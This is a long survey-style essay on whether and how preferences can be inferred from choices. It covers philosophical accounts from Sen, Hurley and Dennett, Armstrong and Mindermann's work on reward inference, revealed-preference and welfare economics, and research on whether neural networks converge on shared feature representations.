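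Wedgwood also argues, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, that Humeans can't explain why rational preferences should be consistent. If preferring A to B just meant expecting more money from A, preferences would be transitive because "more than" is transitive. But rational people don't always choose what brings them the most money on average. A homeowner who pays £300 a year to insure a £200,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 risk of fire loses £100 a year on average, and may still be wise to pay. Wedgwood thinks that rational choices instead maximise a kind of expected goodness. This would explain transitivity if "better than" is transitive, which Broome regards as a matter of logic and Filipović doubts.

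### Sen's dinner guest

Amartya Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that it makes no sense to call a choice function consistent or inconsistent without referring to something outside choice, such as objectives, values or norms.

In his best-known example, which is almost the same as Erna's, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. Politeness explains why the guest breaks the usual rule of consistency. In another example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes what the guest knows about the host, which makes tea in that house less attractive.

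Two statements can contradict each other, but two actions, such as taking an apple on Monday and leaving one on Tuesday, conflict only given some account of what the person was trying to do. Conversely, a guest who meant to be polite but took an apple both times would have satisfied the formal rule and failed by their own standards.

Sen's examples show that an observer needs to know more than the guest's choices, but the missing information may be facts about the guest's own aims and manners. An observer can find out that the guest follows the custom of leaving the last apple, even if the observer thinks the custom is absurd. To show that observers must make value judgements themselves, someone has to argue that observers can't identify the guest's aims without making such judgements.

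### Hurley on reasons and interpretation

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued for this view in *Natural Reasons* (1989). Rules of consistency limit which preferences an interpreter can ascribe only if there are already limits on what preferences can be about. Lewis looked for some of these limits in natural properties, while Hurley looked for them in reasons, such as those we express with "kind", "fair" and "cowardly". She thought that if we can't connect a supposed preference with anything that could count as a reason, we should suspect that we have misinterpreted the person.

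This would fill the gap that Anscombe's saucer of mud exposed in Lewis's account. It also suggests how an interpreter might treat someone who buys only fruit with t, the property of being either sweet or imported but not both. We would find it hard to accept that the buyer wants t for its own sake, and would look for a better description. If the buyer were making strawberry jam, which needs sweet local strawberries and sour imported lemons, the purchases would make sense. But we would then say that the buyer wanted to make jam, and would no longer expect them to buy a sour imported orange.

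On Hurley's view, an interpreter can recognise a great deal of disagreement and weakness of will, as long as the competing considerations are ones that could move somebody. Two people may both care about fairness and kindness but weigh them differently. A smoker who would rather quit acts against their own judgement but still acts for a reason, because smoking is pleasant.

Some urges don't fit this account. Warren Quinn imagined a man who feels compelled to turn on every radio he sees, although he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in turning them on. Anyone who knew this could predict his behaviour well without finding a reason for it. Hurley's defenders can say that he has a compulsion, not a preference, and that an interpreter needs reasons to tell the two apart. A Humean will answer that he has an odd want. Both sides predict the same behaviour, so their disagreement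 is about what counts as a preference.

### Normative assumptions

In reward inference, Armstrong and Mindermann reach a conclusion close to Hurley's. Even complete knowledge of a policy leaves open how to divide it into wants and errors, yet people make this division all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody could deduce from observation alone. They describe the result as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without further premises.

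Their example is a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat it only with the other two tens, which is one of the 990 hands he could hold. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so the hands are compared and the better one wins the money.

If Alice wants the money, she has worked out from the cards that she will almost certainly win. If she wants to seduce Bob and hopes to flatter him by losing, she has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, and Alice acts rationally under both.

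Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decision, and write out two short programs she might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. If we knew she was running the first program, we would conclude that she wants money. But this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Human brains don't label their variables, so an observer would have to work out which state stands for the chance of winning. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's hand would help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann say we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret behaviour like this.

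Their other example is manipulation, in which people who see an advertisement buy a product they would otherwise have ignored. They may be rational throughout and want the product whenever they have seen the advertisement, or they may never have wanted it and the advertisement overrode their judgement. Both interpretations predict the same purchases, with and without the advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same formalism for propaganda, drugs and brain surgery. The first interpretation sounds perverse when a surgeon has changed someone's choices, but those choices can't rule it out.

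In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences also leave out much of what people mean by their values. They hold that people often construct preferences from values and reasons, and that a ranking alone omits the content of the concepts involved. For example, someone may prefer one letter of condolence to another because it is more tactful. To predict their choice between two new letters, an observer needs to know what counts as tactful. Length and formality may go with tact in the first few letters but not in the next one. Whether tact follows any pattern that could be described without evaluative words is a separate question. An observer who already understands tact has a great advantage, although understanding what someone calls tactful doesn't require valuing it.

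### Letting the chooser decide what matters

Mamou defends the moderate Humean by separating the description of a decision from the rules for making it. Savage required a description to include everything relevant. A textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball, for instance, assumes that the bettor cares about the money and not about the colour. Decision theory then tests whether preferences are consistent within the description. Maurice's preferences are irrational if he cares only about where he goes, but not if he also cares about cowardice. He can't claim that both descriptions contain exactly what matters to him, so transitivity does constrain him.

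Jeffrey's decision theory doesn't avoid the problem, although it allows us to calculate the value of "home" by averaging over finer descriptions. Suppose home is worth 10 to Maurice without cowardice and 0 with it, Rome is worth 7, and mountaineering is worth 4. If he thinks both kinds of stay equally likely, home is worth 5, and his ranking of the three holidays has no cycle. But when he chooses, he knows which holiday he would be turning down. Home is then worth 10 against Rome and 0 against mountaineering, and the cycle returns. Mamou argues that rationality doesn't require Maurice to ignore this knowledge and evaluate "home" in general.

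Filipović objects that Mamou's defence also clears Herb of inconsistency. Herb really cares whether he is turning down Volkswagen, so a complete description of what matters to him includes it. People consult the same interests when they describe outcomes as when they rank them, so they will rarely find themselves inconsistent. Mamou does not try to show that every description is reasonable, and accepts that an argument against Humeanism could still succeed at the earlier stage, when outcomes are described.

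In 1996 James Dreier proposed a stricter test, which uses preferences that no choice could express. Maurice would rather turn down Rome and stay at home than go to Rome, and he would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. He should therefore also rank staying at home, having turned down Rome, above mountaineering. He could never choose between these two, because if he turned down mountaineering, his stay at home would be the cowardly kind. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would like that better than mountaineering. The test does constrain Maurice, though Filipović points out that Herb could easily pass it.

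For someone trying to predict choices, it doesn't matter much that Herb passes. His description of what he cares about implies that he will buy Renault if all three shares are available, because the availability of Volkswagen spoils Fiat for him and he prefers Renault to Volkswagen. If he buys something else, the description was wrong. A description is empty only when the chooser can revise it after every choice. If an observer can settle it beforehand, by asking or from other evidence, transitivity constrains the choices that follow. The Humean reply is therefore stronger as an account of prediction than of rationality, although the observer still has to interpret what the chooser says.

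Filipović proposes that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is a rule only for some kinds of decision. An observer could then rely on it for choices about groceries but not for those that involve pride or manners. This seems sensible, but the observer needs a way to tell when pride or manners are involved.

### Whose values, and how many

An interpreter who uses value judgements may read their own values into the chooser. Someone who thinks cowardice is an outdated idea will classify Maurice's trip to the mountains as a mistake, and someone who sees no point in fasting may think that a person who refuses lunch has forgotten to eat. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the way an interpreter divides behaviour into wants and errors also carries information about the interpreter, including their culture and personality. We also can't just ask people to judge their own rationality.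 People tend to overlook their biases, and Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig found in 1983 that the order of questions can change the answers people give about their values.

Defenders can reply that the interpreter needs to judge only what could matter to someone, which covers much more than what matters to the interpreter. An atheist, for example, can see why a believer fasts. This reply is persuasive for familiar human practices, but it helps least with unfamiliar ones, where mistakes are most likely. When a want seems pointless, the interpreter may have misdescribed it or may know too little about the person's way of life.

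Armstrong and Mindermann hope to reduce the risk by finding a minimal set of normative assumptions and learning everything else from data. One candidate is that people choose what they want more often than its opposite. Hardly anyone would reject this assumption, and it rules out the interpretation that someone who regularly buys sweet fruit hates sweetness and nearly always chooses wrongly. But it doesn't identify systematic errors, such as those of a smoker who would rather quit.

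Another candidate is that people don't care about wording for its own sake. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme would certainly save 200 people and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain programme. Other participants saw the same programmes described by the number of deaths, and 78% chose the gamble. Most researchers consider this difference an error. Mamou notes that it is an error only if "saved" and "not dead" describe the same outcome and people care only about the outcome. These assumptions are very plausible, but nobody can infer them from the answers.

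A third candidate is that dates don't matter in themselves. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that some concerns are irrational because they draw arbitrary lines. He imagined a man who cares about future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday, and he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. If Parfit is right, we can also rule out "wants sweet fruit until day 21", at least when nothing relevant happens on that day. Sharon Street replied in 2009 that when we imagine in detail a creature that consistently cares in this way, it seems strange rather than irrational. So not everyone accepts even this weak assumption as a claim about rationality.

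Assumptions like these would let an observer treat ten purchases on ten days as evidence of one preference, but they would not determine whether cowardice makes Maurice's stay at home worse, or whether a buyer cares where fruit comes from.

### Judgements about value or hypotheses about people

The assumption that people don't care about Tuesdays as such can be a hypothesis about human beings or a judgement that nobody has reason to care. Either version lets an observer generalise from Monday to Tuesday. But if someone really is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, the hypothesis is false of that person, while the judgement may still be correct.

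An observer needs the hypothesis to predict what people will do. On the version of Broome's view with requirements of indifference, Herb does prefer one way of buying Fiat to the other, even though he shouldn't. An observer who ignored this preference because it was irrational would predict his purchases badly. Judgements of value can still be useful evidence, because most people mostly care about things that are worth caring about. This is why Maurice's explanation makes sense as soon as we hear it. But other evidence, such as what he says or chooses in new cases, could replace these judgements.

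Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison with "is" and "ought" doesn't change this. What Alice wants is a fact about Alice, so inferring from her call that she wants money is a step from evidence to a hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann treat it that way themselves when they suggest looking inside her decision procedure. An observer needs some theory of what her mental states mean, but that theory doesn't obviously have to include a view about whether money is better than love.

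Deciding what counts as an error is different. Armstrong and Mindermann use human judgements of rationality as their standard, and these judgements evaluate what people do. A psychologist might discover exactly how an advertisement affects the brain and still have to decide whether this is persuasion or manipulation. Similarly, a friend who wants to help the man outside the bar has to decide which of his two preferences to act on, whereas the bar's owner needs only a good prediction of what he will order if he comes in. The friend could try to settle this by the man's own standards, if the man consistently endorses sobriety both inside the bar and outside. If his standards change when he goes in, the friend has to choose between them as well. Someone who thinks that preferences are only patterns in choice will say that the friend is deciding how to treat the man, and that the owner already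 knows everything there is to know about what the man wants.

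## The view that nothing beyond the pattern of choice needs to be found

On the deflationary view, someone who can predict every choice a person would make has nothing more to learn about what that person wants. "She prefers sweet fruit" is short for a long list of choices she would make, much as "this glass is fragile" is short for what would happen if somebody dropped or hit it. If two accounts of someone's preferences agree on every choice the person could face, then on this view they are two ways of writing the same list, and no fact about the person makes one right and the other wrong.

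Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is much less worrying on this view. A deflationist will say that the buyer who wants sweet fruit and the buyer who hates it but nearly always chooses wrongly are the same buyer described in two ways, and that we use the first description because it is easier to work with. The same goes for the Karl who wants green emeralds under his land and the Karl who wants blue ones.

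### Revealed preference in economics

Economists call their version of this view revealed preference theory. Samuelson wanted conditions that an economist could check from purchases alone. Suppose a shopper spends £10 a day on apples and pears. On Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples and two pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only £8. If she always likes more fruit better than less, Monday's choice implies that she prefers Monday's basket and Tuesday's choice implies that she prefers Tuesday's, so no single ranking fits both days.

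Samuelson's condition rules out pairs of purchases like this, and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to longer chains in 1950. Beck explains that the extended condition has the same implications for demand as the utility theory Samuelson wanted to replace. An economist can therefore test whether a shopper's purchases fit a single ranking without knowing whether she buys from habit, hunger or careful thought.

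Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, says the main reason to interpret preferences as patterns of choice is that decision theory then doesn't depend on psychology. People make some choices on impulse and others out of obligation or after long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Economists have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons, whose minds presumably work differently from ours. A theory about consistent choice covers all these cases, but a theory about judgements of what is better may not.

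Thoma also argues that people don't have the mental states that a psychological reading of decision theory requires. Someone drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, a theorist has to distinguish coffee on a day with a meeting from coffee on a day without one, and make similar distinctions for everything else that could affect her choice. But on Monday she just wanted coffee, and didn't form an attitude to having it on a day without meetings. On Thoma's account, the detailed ranking summarises what she would choose and helps us work out the simpler wants behind her choices, such as liking the taste of coffee.

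Thoma does not deny that people have beliefs and desires, so the old objections to behaviourism as a theory of the whole mind don't apply. A more serious objection is that economists often cite preferences to explain what people do, but a pattern of choices can't cause the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that preferences can explain choices by unifying them, even if they don't cause them. Beck argues that preferences can explain choices causally and still leave out psychological detail, as Thoma wants, if a preference is whatever inner state plays a certain causal role, however the brain produces it. This is a good reply to the argument from generality, since a pigeon could have such a state. But if the state's only role is to produce certain choices, it won't help an observer decide between two accounts that predict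 the same choices.

### Dennett's real patterns

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett applied a similar idea to beliefs and desires in general. He held that data contain a real pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every item. Recording a thousand choices between sweet and unsweet fruit takes 1,000 bits. If the buyer took the sweet fruit in all but ten cases, an observer can state that rule and list the positions of the ten exceptions at ten bits each, which takes about 100 bits plus the length of the rule. Dennett thought that desires are real in this sense. Someone who refused to mention them would have to predict a trip to the shop from the shopper's muscle movements, and would miss a regularity that other people can see.

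Patterns can have exceptions, so two interpreters may divide the same behaviour differently into pattern and noise. One may say that a smoker wants to smoke and occasionally makes a half-hearted attempt to stop, while the other says that the smoker wants to quit and keeps slipping. Dennett accepted that the two might make different predictions about particular cases and still do equally well overall. He thought that no deeper fact would then determine which of them was right about what the person believed or wanted.

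This makes the deflationary view more plausible, because it explains why talking about wants is so useful without requiring a hidden item in the brain for each want. The view seems to leave nothing out for people like the bar's owner, who only need to know what customers will order.

### Choices that nobody has seen

The observer in the fruit shop still can't tell which import the buyer will take, and even a deflationist will say that someone who would take the sweet one has different preferences from someone who would take the unsweet one. If a deflationist avoided this gap by identifying preferences with the choices people have actually made, a buyer who had never been offered imports would have no preference between them, and preferences couldn't be used to predict choices.

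Beck uses Thoma's coffee drinker to make a similar point. An economist who watched her only on days without meetings would always give coffee a higher utility than tea. That ranking would fit the record perfectly but fail on the first day with a meeting. According to Beck, Thoma proposes that a description of the options should include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change what the person chooses. This rule is sensible for someone who already knows all the choices she would make, but an economist who has only the record can't apply it to meetings, because no day in the record had one.

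The economist could experiment by giving her a meeting and seeing what she drinks, but would first have to think of meetings as something worth varying. Revealed preference therefore still needs features, as Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) note in passing in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*. If someone picks blueberries over huckleberries, economists predict that she will do so again in a similar situation, but they don't specify what makes a situation similar.

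Dennett's test has the same limitation. If all thousand choices are between local fruits, "takes fruit with t" has the same ten exceptions as "takes fruit with s". Which rule is shorter again depends on the observer's vocabulary. The deflationary view may close the decomposition and content gaps, but it does not narrow the extrapolation gap.

### Predicting people and helping them

Doctors, friends and governments use preferences to decide what would be good for someone, as well as to predict what people will do. Stuart Armstrong explains why this matters in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short post about his theorem with Mindermann. He invents a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. Nobody could ever find evidence for one theory over the other, but an engineer could calculate a satellite's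 orbit from either. (Someone who cared about the welfare of angels would want to know which was true, but most of us can ignore the difference.)

Two accounts of what a person wants can also make identical predictions forever and still call for different help. A comment on Armstrong's post gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. Perhaps they want the coffee, or perhaps they would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. A helper who believes the first account will make them coffee, while one who believes the second will help them cut down. Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound showed how badly a helper can do by acting on the wrong account.

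A deflationist can answer, as with the man outside the bar, that the question is only how to treat the coffee drinker. But the helper still has to act, so it matters whether the pattern of choice can at least supply a rule for helping.

### Ranking options by choice alone

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to construct such a rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They point out that economists can let choices guide policy either because choices reveal people's underlying goals or because choices deserve respect simply as the person's own. Bernheim and Rangel adopt the second reason, which doesn't require a theory of anyone's underlying goals.

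The difficulty is that people choose differently in different circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel describe a *choice situation* by the set of options X and an *ancillary condition* d, which is a circumstance that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how a planner evaluates the options, such as the order of items on a list. They then define

x P\* y if and only if y is never chosen when x is available.

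If someone takes strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty, P\* ranks neither strawberry jam nor taking nothing above the other. In other cases P\* does rank the options, and its rankings never form a cycle. Suppose that a P\* b, b P\* c and c P\* a. When all three are available, the person can't choose b because a is there, c because b is there, or a because c is there. But the person has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices leaves at least as many pairs of options unranked.

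To apply P\*, an economist has to decide which features belong to an option and which belong to the circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that splitting options too finely would make choices uninformative, as it did with Maurice's holidays. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner made the choice instead. A red car would still be red if a planner picked it, but it would no longer be "the car that she picked on Tuesday". This is a reasonable way to separate options from the act of choosing, although Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may separate them differently. The test doesn't help an economist decide between s and t, because both stay the same whoever buys the fruit.

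### Assumptions about mistakes

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008) that choices alone can never show what is good for someone, even if the person is perfectly rational and the data are unlimited. Their *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) gives the example of someone who always shares with others when she can. She may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and be happier if nobody gave her the opportunity. We can't find out by letting her decide whether to have the opportunity, because avoiding it might make her feel guilty too.

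They conclude that economists need assumptions that go beyond choice, and that with sensible assumptions economists can infer both what people want and where people go wrong. Their main example is a woman who bets on a fair coin and chooses differently depending on the previous flips.

| Bet | Pays if heads | Pays if tails | Average | When she chooses it over the other bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
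| A | $120 | $90 | $105 | before seeing any flips |
| B | $85 | $120 | $102.50 | after three heads in a row |

Suppose she has just seen three heads, and a friend has to choose a bet for her. She has chosen each bet when the other was available, so if the friend uses P\* and counts both choices, neither bet ranks above the other and the friend may choose either.

Kőszegi and Rabin would advise the friend to choose A. They assume that she likes money and doesn't care how the coin lands, so they infer from her choices that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads. If she cares only about the average payoff, she must think that the probability of tails is more than 7/13, or about 54%. The actual probability is 50%, so A offers an even chance of $90 or $120, while B offers an even chance of $85 or $120. A is therefore better for anyone who prefers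 more money to less.

The assumption also makes her other choices more informative. Suppose that before seeing any flips she prefers five oranges on heads and five apples on tails to four apples on heads and four oranges on tails, but that after three heads she prefers the option with four fruit. She is giving up a fruit to get oranges on tails, which she now thinks more likely, so she must like oranges more than apples, and her choice reveals this even though she does not act on the preference successfully.

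We could explain her choices just as well by saying that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. On that interpretation she has made no mistake, and B is the better bet for her after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that economists can always invent such a rational explanation. They prefer to attribute a mistake because the gambler's fallacy explains her behaviour in many settings, whereas an odd taste for certain bets would give us no evidence about whether she likes oranges. This is a good reason, but it again depends on judging which explanation is simpler and more natural.

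Bernheim and Rangel could give the same advice, because they allow analysts to exclude choices people make when confused or manipulated. If we exclude her choice after three heads, P\* ranks A above B. But we exclude it only because we think she made a mistake, and we can't tell from her two choices which one is the mistake. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state such judgements openly and to justify them by objective criteria where possible.

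People sometimes identify their own choices as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow and then had them choose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. These revisions are hard to explain if the first choices were exactly what people wanted. A strict deflationist can treat the revisions as further choices made in different circumstances, but a helper has good reason to give them more weight.

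Others doubt that economists should try to correct choices at all. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticises the practice of reconstructing what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. As the title suggests, this practice seems to assume that each of us contains a rational agent with a complete set of preferences. The criticism has more force when people disagree with themselves about what matters than in the coin example, where the woman is wrong about a coin and we can check the probability of tails.

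Addiction can involve both kinds of conflict. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2002 experiment in which Louis Giordano and colleagues asked long-term heroin addicts how much they would pay for a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were currently deprived, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin take this to show that even experienced addicts underestimate cravings they don't currently feel. A helper who knows this can correct for the error. But the man outside the bar stays there because he predicts his craving accurately, so he has no false belief to correct. If he chooses sobriety in some circumstances and wine in others, P\* ranks neither above the other.

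## Do separate learners arrive at the same features?

Even a deflationist needs features to predict choices nobody has seen. If learners with different starting points all come to describe fruit by s and i, and none by t and i, then something outside the learners, in their data or in the world, presumably favours that basis. If they end up with different features after studying the same data, the features reflect the learner.

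If separate learners arrive at the same features, that would support both the view that enough data can supply the features and the view that they are already distinguished in the world. If the learners arrive at different features, that would support the views that an observer has to share the chooser's psychology or add value judgements. But learners may also agree because people produced the data they all studied, which would again favour the psychological view. Researchers can study this with neural networks, because they can train many of them and examine their internal representations.

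### Agreement between networks

A neural network turns each input, such as a picture, into a list of numbers called its *representation* of the input. Researchers can't compare the lists of two networks number by number, but they can check which inputs each network places close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and computing the share of neighbours the two have in common.

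This measure can distinguish {s, i} from {t, i} if we compare the two nearest neighbours of each kind of fruit. For local sweet fruit, these are local unsweet fruit and sweet imports in a network that uses s and i, but local unsweet fruit and unsweet imports in one that uses t and i. The networks share one neighbour out of two, and the same is true of the other three kinds, so the score is 1/2. A score needs a baseline, because two networks that each picked two of the three possible neighbours at random would score 2/3 on average.

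Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that a vision model represented as similar. Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they call the "platonic representation". But the match between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

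They suggest that fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks lean towards simple solutions. They also prove that learners converge in an idealised world. Suppose a learner bases the similarity of observations a and b on how much more often they occur close together than chance would predict:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant.

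If a makes up a tenth of all observations but half of those near b, the logarithm is ln 5, or about 1.6. Suppose each event in the world produces its own picture and its own sentence. The pictures then occur together exactly as often as the sentences do, so a learner who sees only pictures will learn the same similarities as one who reads only sentences.

This is a serious answer to Goodman, because renaming the observations doesn't change how often they occur together. A learner who started with a word for t would get the same similarities as one who started with a word for s. But the similarities depend on where the observations come from. In a bakery's records, sweet local fruit and sweet imported fruit may occur together because they go into the same cakes. In the records of a jam factory that uses sweet local strawberries and sour imported lemons, the fruits with t occur together. The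 proof also requires that pictures and sentences leave nothing out, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

### How much the networks share

Large networks can score as similar by chance. They represent each input as a long list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even when the inputs are unrelated, and they have more layers, which raises the score when researchers report the best match between any two layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by measuring how similar the networks seemed when the captions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the pictures. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, similarity based on the distances between all the inputs had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. When similarity was based on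 shared neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that as networks improve, they become more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

How many neighbours the networks share depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 captioned pictures, but only 0.8% among 15 million. With more pictures, the vision model may match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one that names the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their overlap. When Koepke and colleagues measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend towards greater similarity also levelled off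 in recent language models.

Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so Koepke and colleagues tried longer ones. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off. It was 83–92% of the agreement among vision models on a measure dominated by a few broad differences, but only 51–58% on one that compares the whole order of similarities. The networks seem to share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

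This suggests that preferences will be easier to predict when they depend on broad categories than when they depend on fine distinctions. Separate learners may well agree about what counts as food, which is enough to predict that someone hungry will go to the fruit shop rather than the hardware shop. Someone choosing between two letters of condolence cares about much finer differences, and the learners may not agree about those.

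Other researchers dispute how far the agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible set of links. More capable networks increasingly agreed on which inputs to link, but much less on the lengths of the links. The paper concludes that agreement about relationships extends beyond small neighbourhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one.

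Shi and colleagues also question the correction for size. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85, and they show that it can reverse the correlation in this way even when the representations stay the same. They conclude that whether networks are converging overall is still an open question. The rival studies disagree partly because they compare different relations between inputs. Choosing a similarity measure therefore involves deciding which properties of a representation count, much as Watanabe's weights determined whether the duckling resembled the swans.

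Models of molecules and materials are a useful comparison because they depend less on what people have chosen to photograph or write about. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, some of which work from written chemical formulas and others from the positions of atoms. The models had similar representations of small molecules. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations more like those of the best model.

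But on structures unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models gave similar representations that contained little information. They agreed because they had missed the same differences. Observers who all ignored where fruit comes from would likewise agree about imported fruit, but their agreement would be no evidence that buyers ignore its origin. Edamadaka and colleagues also found that training data influenced the representations more than architecture did, which suggests caution about any convergence among models with overlapping data.

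### Agreement between networks and people

Networks might also converge on the features that people use. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how 162 vision models represent 22,248 pictures of objects. They described each model by 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a score, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. This consistency ranged from almost 0, the level expected by chance, to 0.54. Even two analyses of the same model typically reach only 0.84.

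For each of 1,059 of these dimensions, people then looked at the highest-scoring pictures and judged what the pictures had in common. They found no pattern in 78% of the least widely shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most widely shared. The shared dimensions mostly grouped pictures by kind of object, such as animals or food. Models with more shared dimensions also better predicted which objects people consider similar, and activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects.

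This is good evidence that networks easily learn some features that people find natural, but weaker evidence that the world privileges those features. Mahner and colleagues found that differences in training data did not explain which dimensions were shared, but people had taken and selected the pictures in all the main training sets. People usually photograph a whole dog, not half a dog and part of a hedge. The dimensions that appeared in only one model also contributed as much to that model's similarities as the shared ones did, so looking only at the shared dimensions would miss much of how each model sorts pictures.

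Earlier comparisons with people gave mixed results. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a model's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The models represented food and animals much as people do, but not sports equipment or royal objects. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) adds that people group objects mainly by meaning, while networks group them mainly by appearance.

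Some methods also make networks look more human than they are. Researchers often adjust a network's representation to fit human judgements before they measure how well it matches them. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), the similarity patterns of different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 with one another before such an adjustment and much more strongly afterwards, because the human data had pushed the networks towards the same pattern.

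### Features that depend on the random seed

Knowing that networks represent the same inputs as similar doesn't settle which features they use. To find a network's features, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large dictionary and rewrites each of the first network's representations as a sum of a few dictionary entries. They hope that these entries are the features the first network actually uses.

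Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several sparse autoencoders on the same part of a language model with the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. In one case, where each autoencoder learned a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the dictionaries shared only 30% of them. Some types of sparse autoencoder were more stable than others, but they conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the network's representations, not a complete list of the features the network really uses.

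The size of the dictionary also affects which features are found. Patrick Leask and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones lack, and that many entries can be divided further. For example, they could split one entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This is a problem for the proposal to find out what someone wants by looking inside them, because even interpreters with complete access to a network list different features if they start with different seeds or dictionary sizes.

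A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), makes the disagreement seem less serious. It found that the features that reappear with different seeds carry most of the information the network needs for its predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and most respond to rare details of how a text is written. Groups of unstable features from different seeds can also cover the same range of variation but divide it differently, as one observer might describe fruit by sweetness and size and another by their sum and difference.

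That difference matters to an observer who assumes that people care about only a few features, because a preference for sweetness alone involves both features in the second description. It doesn't matter to an observer who fits weighted sums without that assumption. A feature that helps little in predicting text may still matter a great deal to the person whose preferences we are trying to infer.

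Shi and colleagues prove that the starting values can matter however much data there is. They study a simple network that compresses an input x with a matrix E and reconstructs it with a matrix W, so that its output is WEx. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E by VE and W by WV<sup>−1</sup> gives the same output because the two changes cancel, so the data can't determine V. Similarly, different combinations of planner and reward function can give the same policy.

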